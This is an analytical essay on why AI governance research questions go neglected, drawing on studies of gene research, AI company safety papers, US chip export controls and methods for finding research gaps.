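A person with the skills and time for a neglected question still needs somebody to pay for the work. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that there were few places where he could have studied compute. He was too technical for people in international relations and too political for engineers. He thought the subject didn't really fit into academia, and he said no mainstream think tank had tried to treat it as a field. CSET had published reports on chips by then, but mostly about China's access to them. Heim considered himself lucky that GovAI hired him.

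Universities, companies, funders, campaign groups and governments each have reasons to prefer some questions over others. A question that suits none of them can go unworked even if many people inside them think it matters.

### What academic fields reward

University departments hire and promote people whose work their colleagues can judge. A study of how to inspect a data centre may contain too little new engineering for an engineering journal and too much for a journal of international relations. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model reasons from the numbers inside it, as an example of a topic that suits universities well. Academics can do this work without the largest models and it lends itself to publishable papers, but both would be true even if the topic were unimportant.

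It is hard to measure how much such advantages distort AI governance, because nobody has a complete list of the questions researchers could work on. Geneticists do have a list of the roughly 20,000 human genes that carry instructions for making proteins, and anyone can count the papers on each.

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, gathered data on 430 physical, chemical and biological properties of these genes. They trained a statistical model to predict the number of papers on a gene from its properties, and tested it on genes left out of the training. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. A model using only fifteen of the properties, including the length of the gene and how much of its product the body makes, did nearly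 as well. Scientists had already suspected that all fifteen made a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods.

Genes that have already been studied also attract more research. Genes that scientists had written about by 1991 made up 16% of all genes but 49% of the literature in 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87. So someone could predict fairly well how much attention a gene got without knowing anything about its role in disease.

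Scientists pay more attention to important genes. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show certain signs of importance, such as links to human traits in surveys of the whole genome, but they received thirteen times as much attention. The comparison is rough because a gene that is three times as likely to matter may also matter more when it does. Individual cases are easier to judge. One gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, yet nobody followed this up until shortly before 2018.

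Funders mostly reinforced the pattern. Stoeger and colleagues predicted how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) divided its money between genes, using the genes' properties and the history of research on related genes. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with actual funding. Adding more than 3,000 features that described known links between genes and diseases raised it only to 0.73, and those features alone gave 0.43. The NIH's special grants for exploratory research, which don't require preliminary data, reproduced the same imbalance. Offering these grants was evidently not enough to move money to little-studied genes, perhaps because the same scientists applied for them. This is evidence about one medical funder, and a small foundation that pays for AI research may behave differently.

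A follow-up study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024), looked for the stage at which scientists drop neglected genes. Modern experiments can test most human genes at once, and they do turn up neglected ones. The paper examined 148 studies of how gene activity changes under different conditions. Together the studies found changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts named only 161. An abstract has no room for thousands of genes, but the scientists chose to name genes that were much better studied than the rest. Later papers that cited these studies showed the same preference.

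Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically earned more citations, although they found no significant difference for the large-scale experiments. This contradicts the obvious explanation for the neglect, that papers on obscure genes earn fewer citations, which is the sort of incentive that Yudkowsky's model of academia relies on. Perhaps a paper on an obscure gene has to be unusually good to get published at all, in which case an average scientist wouldn't gain by switching. Even so, the fear of losing citations seems to be mistaken, and it may partly explain why scientists avoid neglected genes.

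Convenience may explain more. Among the yes-or-no factors Richardson and colleagues tested, the most informative was whether a public catalogue offered a plasmid (a ready-made ring of DNA used in experiments) for the gene. Scientists may choose genes for which they can get materials. Or popular genes may have more plasmids because more laboratories make them, as Richardson and colleagues cautiously suggest.

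Datasets may have a similar effect in AI governance. Researchers can download Epoch AI's figures on training compute and start studying its growth the same day, but to study how cloud companies check their customers, they have to persuade the companies to talk. If they choose topics as geneticists do, they will keep writing papers on compute growth long after research on customer checks has become more useful.

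### What AI companies study

Companies have more money for AI research than universities do, and they also have the models. To find out how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI used this advantage, Delaney and colleagues collected every relevant paper they could find from the three companies between January 2022 and July 2024. They included technical work on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse, and sorted the 80 papers they found into eleven categories.

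Thirty-one papers, or 39%, were about making better use of human feedback in training. Another 19 were about interpretability, ten about making models reliable on unusual inputs, and nine about testing models for dangerous abilities. The other seven categories had eleven papers in total. Two of these categories had none: the risks that arise when several AI systems interact, and ways to limit the harm from a model that may not share its developer's aims.

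Delaney and colleagues explain this pattern by asking what a company gains from each kind of research, which may improve its reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more likely to give helpful answers, so a company has a commercial reason to pay for it. Delaney and colleagues expected three categories to stay neglected unless governments, philanthropists or universities stepped in: interactions between AI systems; building systems that are safe by design, for example with mathematical proofs of how they will behave; and deliberately creating small examples of deceptive models to study.

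The sorting is fairly trustworthy, because Delaney and colleagues read each title and abstract themselves, used a language model as a check, and published the list of papers. They also corrected the first version, which had left out relevant papers because of faulty code. But each paper could belong to only one category, and with 80 papers, moving a single paper changes a category's share by more than one percentage point. A company with no papers in a category may still have studied the subject. DeepMind had published on interactions between AI systems in general, but Delaney and colleagues found nothing within their scope specifically about making those interactions safe. The count is also more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of what the companies are studying in 2026.

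*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) partly updated the earlier findings. It covered January 2020 to March 2025, added Meta and Microsoft, and compared the companies with six American universities. Companies still concentrated their research on testing models and getting them to behave as intended, and still did very little research on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. This is consistent with the earlier prediction about interacting systems, though the two studies define their categories differently.

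Strauss and colleagues mainly wanted to know who studies AI after its release, which Delaney and colleagues had left out. They searched the titles and abstracts of 9,439 papers on generative AI for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, and divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Only 4% of company research and 6% of university research fell into the areas they had chosen.

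These percentages make the neglect look worse than it is, because they are shares of all research on generative AI, including work on making models more capable. Only about 17% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' concerned safety or reliability. Comparing the two groups area by area is more informative. The table divides the counts by each group's total output.

| Area | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
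|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 8 | 16 |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows fit the idea that companies study what improves their products. A chatbot that invents facts annoys paying customers, so companies devoted twice as large a share of their research to accuracy as universities did. Companies devoted only about a third as large a share as universities to misinformation, which mostly harms people other than their customers.

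Commercial motives can't explain the rows where both groups published almost nothing. Strauss and colleagues point out that only companies can see how millions of people use their products. A university researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot is addictive needs months of real conversation records, which the company has little reason to share. The company could do the study itself, but it has a reason not to. Strauss and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers limited access to these records, with legal protection for companies that cooperate.

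The individual figures are less reliable than the broad contrast. To find papers on medicine, Strauss and colleagues searched for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", which would miss a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnosis. Their searches could also include irrelevant papers. Only 18% of the papers they found on finance were about safety or reliability, so many of the others may have used AI to analyse markets. The row on persuasion and addiction is based on the equivalent of 22 papers, only six of them from companies.

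Strauss and colleagues used a language model to sort the safety papers into categories, and they don't mention anyone checking the results. They name three different models in different places as the one that did it. They also left out system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, although these discuss risks such as persuasion. They work for a project that campaigns for AI companies to disclose more. This may have influenced which areas they called high-risk, though it doesn't make their conclusion wrong.

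Companies' research choices also affect researchers elsewhere, who build on their work. In this dataset, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. If newcomers take their questions from heavily cited papers, a subject that companies neglect may also attract fewer academics.

The two studies found different gaps because the researchers worried about different harms. Delaney and colleagues were concerned with large-scale accidents and misuse, so their categories don't cover a chatbot that gives bad financial advice. Strauss and colleagues were concerned with everyday harms, which they say are neglected partly because of the attention given to remote catastrophes. A newcomer who read only one of the studies would miss the gaps described in the other.

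### Which risks governments and companies write rules about

Researchers can also look for gaps in the rules themselves. An analysis on an online forum scored 21 prominent laws, international declarations, voluntary frameworks and company policies on how they dealt with 29 kinds of AI risk. A document got 0 if it didn't mention a risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it contained specific provisions to address it, and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64. With the risks grouped into eight broad areas, 58% of document-area pairs scored 0 and another 30% scored 1.

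Rule-makers paid the most attention to risks they already had suitable tools to address. The risk of losing control of AI systems had the highest average score, 1.04, and companies can address it with the safety tests they already run. Economic risks, such as job losses and the concentration of power in a few firms, had the lowest, at 0.30. Dealing with job losses would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to work together. Scientists similarly chose to study genes that suited their methods. The companies' own policies had the highest scores of all on loss of control and close to zero on economic risks. A company is unlikely to write binding rules against its own market power.

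These averages are a poor measure of how well the rules protect anyone. Suppose that two of the 21 documents were strong laws that dealt fully with economic risks, and that the other 19 didn't mention them. The average would be 6/21, or 0.29, almost the same as the actual figure. People don't need every document to cover a risk, as long as the right law where they live covers it. The analysis also left out general laws on employment and competition, which can apply to AI without mentioning it. One person chose and scored the documents, and published the reasons for each score so others can check them. Two readers could still easily disagree about whether a vague paragraph deserves a 1 or a 2.

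The scores are more useful for deciding where to look. A row of zeros on how countries should coordinate in an AI emergency is a reason to ask the officials who handle other emergencies whether they have a plan, since they may have one despite the zeros.

### How campaigners choose their causes

Governments often take up an issue because campaigners press them to, but campaigners can't take up every issue. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter studied how organisations working on human rights, war and disarmament choose theirs. She found that a few large organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups, journalists and diplomats take an issue seriously once a gatekeeper adopts it, while issues the gatekeepers decline tend to stay obscure, however much suffering is involved.

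Carpenter argues that staff at these organisations consider an issue's merits, but also who else is working on it, whether it fits their organisation's existing work, and what their partners will think. Two organisations may both pass over an issue that falls between their areas, much as compute fell between two academic disciplines.

One of her main examples is autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The roboticist Noel Sharkey was warning about them by 2007, and in 2009 he and a few other academics founded a committee to press for limits. For several years the leading disarmament groups did not campaign on the issue. The weapons sounded like science fiction, and these groups had other campaigns to run, including one against cluster bombs. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. An international coalition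 launched its campaign the following April, with the support of Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. Governments began informal talks at the United Nations in 2014 and formal ones in 2017.

The arguments themselves had changed much less than who was making them. That supports Carpenter's account but doesn't prove it, because armed drones had also become far more prominent in the news by 2012, and Human Rights Watch may have responded to the same events as everyone else. Adoption by a gatekeeper also led only to discussion, not to a treaty.

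If Carpenter is right, silence on an issue among campaign groups is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them may only be following one large organisation. The best use of a new argument may then be to take it to the organisation that others watch. The AI governance field has no single equivalent of Human Rights Watch, but it is small, and Heim's subject, compute governance, benefited greatly from being based at an institute that others in the field already knew.

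### Why attention arrives suddenly

As Wiblin observed, officials are busy with this year's problems. That explains why they ignore most issues, but not why they sometimes rush to deal with one that people have been describing for years. Another political scientist, John Kingdon, gave the best-known explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in Washington in the late 1970s about health and transport policy.

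Kingdon concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps because of a disaster or a new statistic. Specialists develop and debate proposals, often for years and often with no particular problem in mind. Politics changes through elections, new appointments and shifts in public mood. A policy window is a short period when all three line up and someone with a proposal ready can attach it to a problem politicians want to solve. If nobody has a workable proposal, the window closes and officials move on.

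The American rule of January 2026, under which officials judge sales of AI chips to China case by case, is a small test of Kingdon's account. If he is right, the idea should be older than the decision, and by 2021 CSET had already proposed distinguishing between Chinese buyers. Politics should also have shifted, and in December 2025 President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. The problem had changed less, since Anderljung had warned in 2021 that refusing too many sales would push China to build up its own chip industry.

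Almost any policy would pass that test, because somebody has usually proposed something similar before and some political event has usually just happened. It is harder to explain why one idea became policy while others of the same age did not. Avin's scheme to make cloud companies check on their largest customers appeared in the same 2021 list as CSET's proposals but has progressed much more slowly. Kingdon found that proposals survive if officials think they can carry them out. The Commerce Department could change on its own how it reviewed licence applications, whereas Avin's scheme needs new legal duties and a regulator able to make spot checks. This fits Kingdon's account, but there is a simpler explanation that also fits. Nvidia stood to earn a lot from the new rule, and nobody would earn much from Avin's scheme.

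A window favours whatever people have already prepared, and research that starts when it opens is often too late to affect the decision.

Suppose windows on some subject open at random, once every five years on average, and stay open for six months. If a proposal takes a year to work out, someone who begins when a window opens will miss it, but someone who begins while it is closed has a chance of e^(−1/5), or about 82%, of finishing before the next one opens. They may then wait years for anyone to read the proposal, and few employers will pay for that.

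In 2023, when AI governance had been in the news for about half a year, Heim told Wiblin that many people felt drawn to work on policy immediately. He thought this was right for many of them but perhaps not for everyone, because in five years another opportunity could arise that nobody had foreseen. Heim was on a policy team at GovAI that worked on current decisions, while some of his colleagues there had the job of thinking about what might come next.

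## Work that exists but cannot be seen

When Heim spoke to Wiblin and Harris in June 2023, his list of open research questions was still only in his head. Someone else who thought of one of these questions and searched for it might have found nothing and concluded that nobody had considered it. Such a question is an apparent gap, meaning that it looks unworked only because the work on it is unpublished, secret or done in another field.

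A researcher who finds nothing published on a question may conclude that nobody has worked on it, and spend a year repeating what an official has already done. Another researcher, who knows that governments keep secrets, may assume that officials are dealing with a question when none of them has thought about it. Neither is likely to discover the mistake, because officials often can't discuss their work and have little reason to announce that they are not working on something.

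### How work drops out of view

Many ideas never get written down. Heim thought the rush of interest in AI in 2023 had made this worse, because people who had ideas were too busy to publish them. The loss is often small, since by his account these people had thought about a question but not studied it in depth. A newcomer who finds the right person can learn most of what that person has worked out in one conversation.

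Months of work can go unseen when a project is abandoned. Heim didn't tell Wiblin who had got stuck working on compute before him or what had stopped them, so listeners learned that earlier projects had existed but not what to avoid.

When researchers go into government, their early papers stay public, but their later work, which draws on better information, is confidential. To readers, they may seem to have lost interest once they were hired. In the case of chips, readers can learn about what happened next because many of the officials involved have since talked to journalists.

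### Chip controls before October 2022

The US government was restricting chip sales to China long before AI governance researchers took an interest. In 2015 the Commerce Department, worried about military uses of supercomputers, put several of China's national supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which names organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, counted roughly 180 Chinese organisations on the list.

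A separate list named technologies that needed a licence for export to any Chinese buyer. It covered some chips and the most advanced lithography machines, but not GPUs. Officials had also approved most licence applications. American sales of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, largely because the controls had come to cover less of that equipment. When Khan wrote, the Commerce Department was considering whether to add AI chips to the list, as part of a review that a 2018 law required.

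Officials had meanwhile found a way to control chips made abroad. After the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese technology company, on its Entity List in 2019, some firms kept supplying the company from factories outside the United States. In 2020 the department stopped much of this with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The 2022 controls on AI chips relied on the same rule.

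The next public step came in March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, published its final report. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse nearly all licences to sell China advanced lithography machines, with the goal of staying two generations ahead in chips. *AI Technology Is in the Crosshairs of National Security Restrictions* reports that the Commission concluded that controls on advanced hardware would probably do more for national security than controls on any other component of AI. Newspapers covered the proposal at once. The Financial Express, for example, carried a Reuters report titled *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*.

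After that, the work continued out of public view. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes it, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2021 Khan and several colleagues from CSET had joined the Biden administration, as had Chris McGuire, who had led research at the Commission. During the presidential transition, they already had instructions to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. They later extended the plan to AI chips, and Biden approved it by early 2022.

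Few people knew about the preparations, which stayed hidden for more than a year and a half. Alan Estevez became the government's top export-control official that spring. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* reports that only after starting the job did he learn, over breakfast with two White House officials, that they were planning something big. The public got its first hint in September, when news emerged that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could no longer sell their best AI chips to China. According to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, this partial disclosure caused confusion until the full rules came out on 7 October.

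An outsider who had read everything in print would have predicted the equipment controls, but not how strict the chip controls would be. The Commission had recommended controls on equipment but warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would hurt American industry. For the most powerful AI chips, it wanted sellers to certify that Chinese buyers would not use them for human-rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and to report quarterly how many they had sold and to whom. Instead, the government blocked almost all sales of these chips to China. Doug O'Laughlin, a semiconductor analyst, called this one of the biggest surprises.

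The goal had also changed by September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* said that before that speech, neither the Trump nor the Biden administration had explained what national security, beyond its traditional scope, meant for such controls.

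Much of this history comes from people who helped make the policy and may want it to look well planned. Many of them spoke anonymously, as did most of the officials and executives who were sources for an account the NZ Herald ran soon after the announcement. But the reports of 2020 and 2021 were published before the controls existed, so at least the ideas were not invented afterwards.

### For which purposes was compute governance unworked?

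In 2021, a small group with the president's support was already working full time on compute governance as a way to hold back China's armed forces and its AI industry, so the area was not neglected for that purpose. Outsiders missed this work partly because of secrecy, but also because the public writing on it used different terms. Heim searched for "AI and compute", while the Commission and CSET wrote about semiconductor manufacturing equipment and chokepoints. Much of what he was looking for was free to read in the literature on trade and security.

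A newcomer could easily have repeated this work. Khan, one of the contacts that Anderljung and Carlier suggested in June 2021, had joined the administration by then or joined soon afterwards, and he presumably couldn't have told a caller what he was working on. Someone who spent that summer working out which chips the United States should stop selling to China would not have known that a team in the administration was working on the same question and could also write the rule.

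There is much less sign of work on safety. That work would involve checking what any developer, including an American one, is training and stopping a run that looks dangerous. The Commission's quarterly reports on chip sales come closest. A government could have used them, like the register of large chip owners that Heim proposed two years later, to see who held powerful chips and how many. But the reports would have covered only sales to China, so a company training a model in California would have had nothing to report.

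Some officials worried about more than the military balance. Several told WIRED they had artificial general intelligence in mind, usually defined as AI that outperforms people in every intellectual field. Others mentioned automated hacking and synthetic bioweapons. Still others had no special concern about AI and pointed to Chinese missiles. CSET had started with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which also funded work on the risks of advanced AI. CSET had also asked which export controls would serve aims such as stability. So some of the people who cared about competition also cared about safety.

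The controls still did not regulate how carefully American companies trained their models. The law partly explains this. Export law deals mainly with what foreigners can obtain, and a former Commerce official told The Wire China that the team had stretched the existing statutes as far as they would go. Officials may also have worked on domestic monitoring in secret. But the former officials interviewed in 2025 described their plans and fears at length, and neither article mentions a plan to inspect American developers. This is only moderate evidence that no such work existed, because the journalists were asking about China.

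Heim was therefore wrong that nobody was working on compute, but close to right about the part he took up.

### Whether the experts had it in hand

Officials may not usbe as far ahead of outsiders as the controls of October 2022 might suggest. NSCAI had already described agencies that were short of technical staff. It found that Commerce's advisory committee of about twenty experts on emerging technology had not met between June 2018 and May 2020. The 2018 law required the department to identify new technologies that were essential to national security and not yet controlled. More than two years later it had not named one, according to NSCAI's *Technology Protection*.

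The small team that wrote the 2022 controls was more capable than this, but its first attempt left a loophole. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China to stay just within the limits, and Commerce banned them a year later. The Commission had recommended that outside technical advisers see every proposed rule on emerging technologies before it took effect. We can't know whether they would have caught the loophole, but how a manufacturer would redesign its chips is an obvious question for an engineer, and secrecy limited how many engineers could ask it.

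A public study can be useful even when officials have already done the same analysis, because other researchers can check it, legislators can cite it, and it remains available after the officials leave. The Wire China reported that by September 2025 many specialist staff had left the Commerce Department and the National Security Council had lost much of its technical expertise. Someone who stayed out of chip policy in 2025 because the government had handled it well in 2022 would have been relying on officials, many of whom had left.

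A few experts in the right offices produced a major policy, and some of them now work in public again. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) advised Congress on how to strengthen the controls on chipmaking equipment. But the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) had warned that the United States lacked the expertise and interagency arrangements to assess such measures fully, and the experts' policy had not fixed these gaps.

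### AI policy jobs in the British government

Outsiders can also miss work that isn't secret. A commenter on an effective altruism forum argued that AI policy, though very important, was by then mainstream and probably less neglected than readers thought. The British government had more than 50 jobs in AI policy, and each one it advertised drew 50 to 100 applicants. A Canadian research council was also keen to fund the subject.

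Another reader replied that most of those applicants were not interested in the risk that AI could destroy humanity, and that someone who took such a job with that risk in mind would be one of very few in the world. The commenter agreed that few civil servants thought about this risk, but added that if very powerful AI was still decades away, the government would have hundreds of experienced experts by the time it arrived. As with chips, both sides could be right, because they were counting people who worked on different goals.

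The exchange almost certainly predates the AI Safety Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 and later renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute alone now employs more people than the commenter counted, and testing models for severe dangers is central to its work. This makes the original claim truer than it was and the reply much weaker. Neither figure shows how many British officials work on a particular question, such as how to inspect a data centre. The number of applicants is also a poor guide, since a hundred people may apply for a post and none of them may know how a chip works.

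### What an abandoned project could tell the next person

Scientists call it the file-drawer problem when positive results get published and negative ones don't. Readers then see a distorted record and can't learn from the failures. Policy research has a worse version of this problem, because a project that gets stuck often doesn't produce even a negative result.

A simple model shows how much time unreported failures can waste. Suppose there are four ways to tackle a question and only one works, but nobody can tell which. Each researcher picks one, spends three months on it, and gives up if it fails. If nobody reports failures, researchers choose blindly among all four, and finding the one that works takes an average of four attempts, or twelve months of work. There is a 32% chance that nobody has found it after four attempts. If everyone reports failures, no one repeats them, so the average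 falls to two and a half attempts, and four are always enough.

Researchers tend to start with the most obvious approach rather than choose blindly, so more effort is wasted when failures go unreported. If the obvious approach is a dead end and ten people try it one after another, nine of them lose three months each, and the approach that works stays untested.

A short public note could prevent much of this. The writer would gain little, and few people enjoy publicizing a failure, but the note might take only half a day to write. Three months is about 65 working days, so the note would save time on balance if it had even a one-in-fifty chance of sparing one person the same dead end.

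The most useful part of a note about abandoned work is the reason the work stopped. Suppose a student set out in 2020 to study how cloud companies check their customers, and gave up because none of them would answer questions. If the student's note explained this, a reader in 2026 would know to check whether the companies still refuse to talk, or to look for a former employee. A reader who saw only "I tried this and it didn't work" might wrongly conclude that the idea itself was bad. The note should also give the date, how far the work got and how to reach the author.

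Officials can't publish notes like this about confidential work, but a researcher about to join a government can write one before the job starts, listing the questions they are leaving unfinished and which ones they would like somebody else to take.

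## How individuals find gaps

Few researchers record the questions they have dropped, so a newcomer usually has to find gaps some other way. Several methods exist, but none is reliable, because most of the candidate gaps they produce turn out to be already being worked on, impossible to fill or less important than they looked.

### What a common belief implies

One method is to take something many people in a field already believe and work out what follows from it. Heim did this in hindsight when he argued that anyone who expected OpenAI to matter should have expected compute to matter too.

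A more recent belief is that AI companies may soon automate most of their own research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of this automation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined what the request would involve. Anyone who agreed to hold back would gain by cheating, so each company or country would want to check on the others. With today's technology, that could mean large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, and a plan to slow one risky activity could halt everything. The letter's supporters therefore have a reason to ask who is building better ways to check.

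A chain of reasoning becomes less reliable as it gets longer. Someone who is 80% sure of each of four independent steps should be only about 41% sure of the conclusion. The starting belief may also be wrong. IFP thought that even full automation might only sustain the current rate of AI progress. It therefore favoured measures that would be cheap or useful even if the risks proved unlikely. This is also a sensible way to choose research questions.

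### What a steep trend leads to

A researcher can find a gap by starting from a trend, which takes less interpretation than starting from a belief. The researcher finds a quantity that is changing fast, assumes it will continue, and asks what else would have to change as a result. In his 2025 remarks, Heim described how IFP had estimated the electricity that AI data centres would need and found that it was rising steeply. IFP then asked where in the United States companies could build the data centres, and the answer could help officials with permits. Many people can project a trend, but the question to ask next is less obvious and often more useful.

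People can also find gaps by extrapolating falling trends. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, the cost of a $100 million training run falls to $100,000 in under seven years. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin made a similar extrapolation and concluded that governments could restrict access to powerful models through chips for perhaps five or ten years. He then asked what would protect people afterwards. Later he suggested a business that would use AI to find flaws in software and get them fixed before attackers found them. He hadn't seen this discussed much among people worried about extinction, though computer security firms may well have been considering it.

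Trends change, and early measurements of them can be badly wrong. Heim's later estimate of the doubling time of compute, for example, was nearly twice OpenAI's. People who start from a famous graph also tend to ask the same first question.

### What officials will need in five years

Wiblin thought that more problems look neglected when someone asks what the issues will be in five years. A newcomer can do this by taking a decision that governments have started to discuss and imagining the official who will have to carry it out.

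In September 2026, for example, American and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. It was not yet operating in mid-November, and senior officials still relied largely on contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Whoever runs such a system will need to know which incidents count, who contacts the other government, and how much a government must reveal about the model involved. A newcomer could start working on all of these questions without access to secret information.

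In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws lessons for AI from nuclear arms control and recommends preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. The opening may never come, or it may come in one year rather than five. Heim suggested asking whether a policy idea would still help in the worst futures one can imagine. The same test works for research questions, and a question that matters in several futures is a safer choice than one that matters in a single forecast.

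### Crossing risks with organisations

A newcomer can also list risks down the side of a page and organisations along the top, then mark who works on what. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* should make this easier. The project aims to give the public a map of the people and groups who could shape American AI policy, including what they work on and where the gaps are.

A grid of the 45 governance organisations in the 2025 headcount against the 29 risks in the forum analysis of AI rules would have 1,305 cells. Most of the empty cells would mean nothing, because even if every organisation worked on five risks, 83% of the cells would be empty. An empty row, a risk with no organisation marked against it, would be much more informative. If the organisations chose their five risks at random, the chance that all 45 missed a particular one would be about 1 in 5,000. An empty row therefore probably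 has a cause, such as a lack of funders or a different name for the same work, and the newcomer should try to find it.

The marks can mislead, because an organisation's website may list a risk that only one employee studies, one day a week. The grid also leaves out any risk that nobody has named. It would have missed compute governance too, because compute governance is a way of dealing with many risks and isn't itself a risk. A second grid, with risks down the side and the tools governments could use along the top, might have revealed the gap.

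### Unusual skills and tedious work

Some people do better to start by listing the skills they have that few others in the field share. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya writes that the work of verifying AI agreements needs people such as arms-control veterans, salespeople and engineers who build hardware for high-frequency trading. The trading engineers build equipment that handles network traffic with almost no delay, which an inspector would need to copy a data centre's traffic without slowing it down.

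People can go wrong by looking for a problem that uses all their training, as Heim did at first. He later told compiler engineers, who write the programs that translate code into chip instructions, that they wouldn't be building compilers in AI governance. But they know how software is made to run on hardware, and that knowledge could help governments design better export controls.

Tedious work is another sign of a gap, as Hochman found when he phoned state environmental departments. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites manufacturers' data sheets for prefabricated data centres and a federal survey of commercial buildings. Working out how a hidden data centre would differ from a warehouse takes figures like these, and few people enjoy collecting them.

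Boring work can also be useless, and AI is taking over some of it. David (in Somerville) (2026) published *Recent work on AI workload verification*, an overview of the subject, in December. He was not an expert, but he published it because he thought it filled a gap. He had started reading only in early November and used AI agents heavily. If agents keep improving at this, the neglected tedious work will increasingly be work that can't be done from a desk, such as persuading a data centre manager to talk.

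### Lists of open questions

The easiest way to find a gap is to read a list that somebody else has written. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, is one such list, written for technical researchers and funders. It covers technical work that can show where governments need to act, assess whether a proposed action would help, or provide ways to enforce it. The list is incomplete, according to its abstract.

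Funders publish lists too. In 2025 Open Philanthropy published a guide to 21 research directions with about a hundred example projects, though these were for technical safety, not governance. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, sets out research priorities in its *Funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*. HEMs are changes to AI chips, or to the software on them, that would help outsiders check how people use the chips. Longview's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* named at least ten areas, including AI systems with secret loyalties and oversight of government use of AI. Scientific bodies also set priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a section that arranges them by policy area, which is useful to people who know which officials they want to help.

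A problem that somebody has noticed and put on a list may still have nobody working on it, though readers of the list could easily assume otherwise. Suppose 200 readers of a list of 100 problems each pick one to work on, and 160 of them choose among the 20 most attractive. Those 20 problems get eight people each on average. If the other 40 readers choose at random among the remaining 80 problems, about 48 of the 80 get nobody.

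A funder's list shows what somebody is willing to pay for. But a call for proposals can attract many people to the same question at once, and applicants may not learn who else received money until the work appears. Calls also close. The one on power concentration stopped taking applications on 2 July 2026, so an idea that Longview still thinks is important may now have no obvious source of money. Before starting on a listed problem, a newcomer can look for papers that cite the list and ask the list's authors which items they would now remove.

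### Checking a candidate

A search for existing work has to cover several fields, because each has its own words for the same thing. Arms control researchers have written for decades about how to verify treaties, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on work from as early as 1972. Computer scientists may call a related problem "proof of learning", which means showing that a model came from a particular training run. A trade lawyer would look under "end-use checks". The same word can also mean different things. In the Singapore Consensus, the section on verification is about checking that an AI system works as specified, so someone who counted it as work on treaties would think the field larger than it is.

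The next step is to list people who would know. Acknowledgements are a good source because they name people who have already been willing to help. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) came out of a programme run by Arcadia Impact, and thanks eight people for input in addition to the programme's support. One of them, James Petrie, also attended the Berkeley workshop for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The field is small enough that a few emails can reach a noticeable share of its experts.

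Heim's question was "why is nobody working on this?" This is better than asking whether an idea is good, because it prompts people to mention unpublished work, failed attempts and practical obstacles. Suppose somebody is already working on the question without publicizing it, and each expert has a 40% chance of knowing about the work and being free to say so. You probably won't find out by asking one expert, but asking five gives a 92% chance. That figure assumes the five have separate sources of information, so an engineer, an official, a lawyer and two academics are much more useful than five colleagues at one institute. An official who can't discuss current work may still be able to say whether a public study would be useful.

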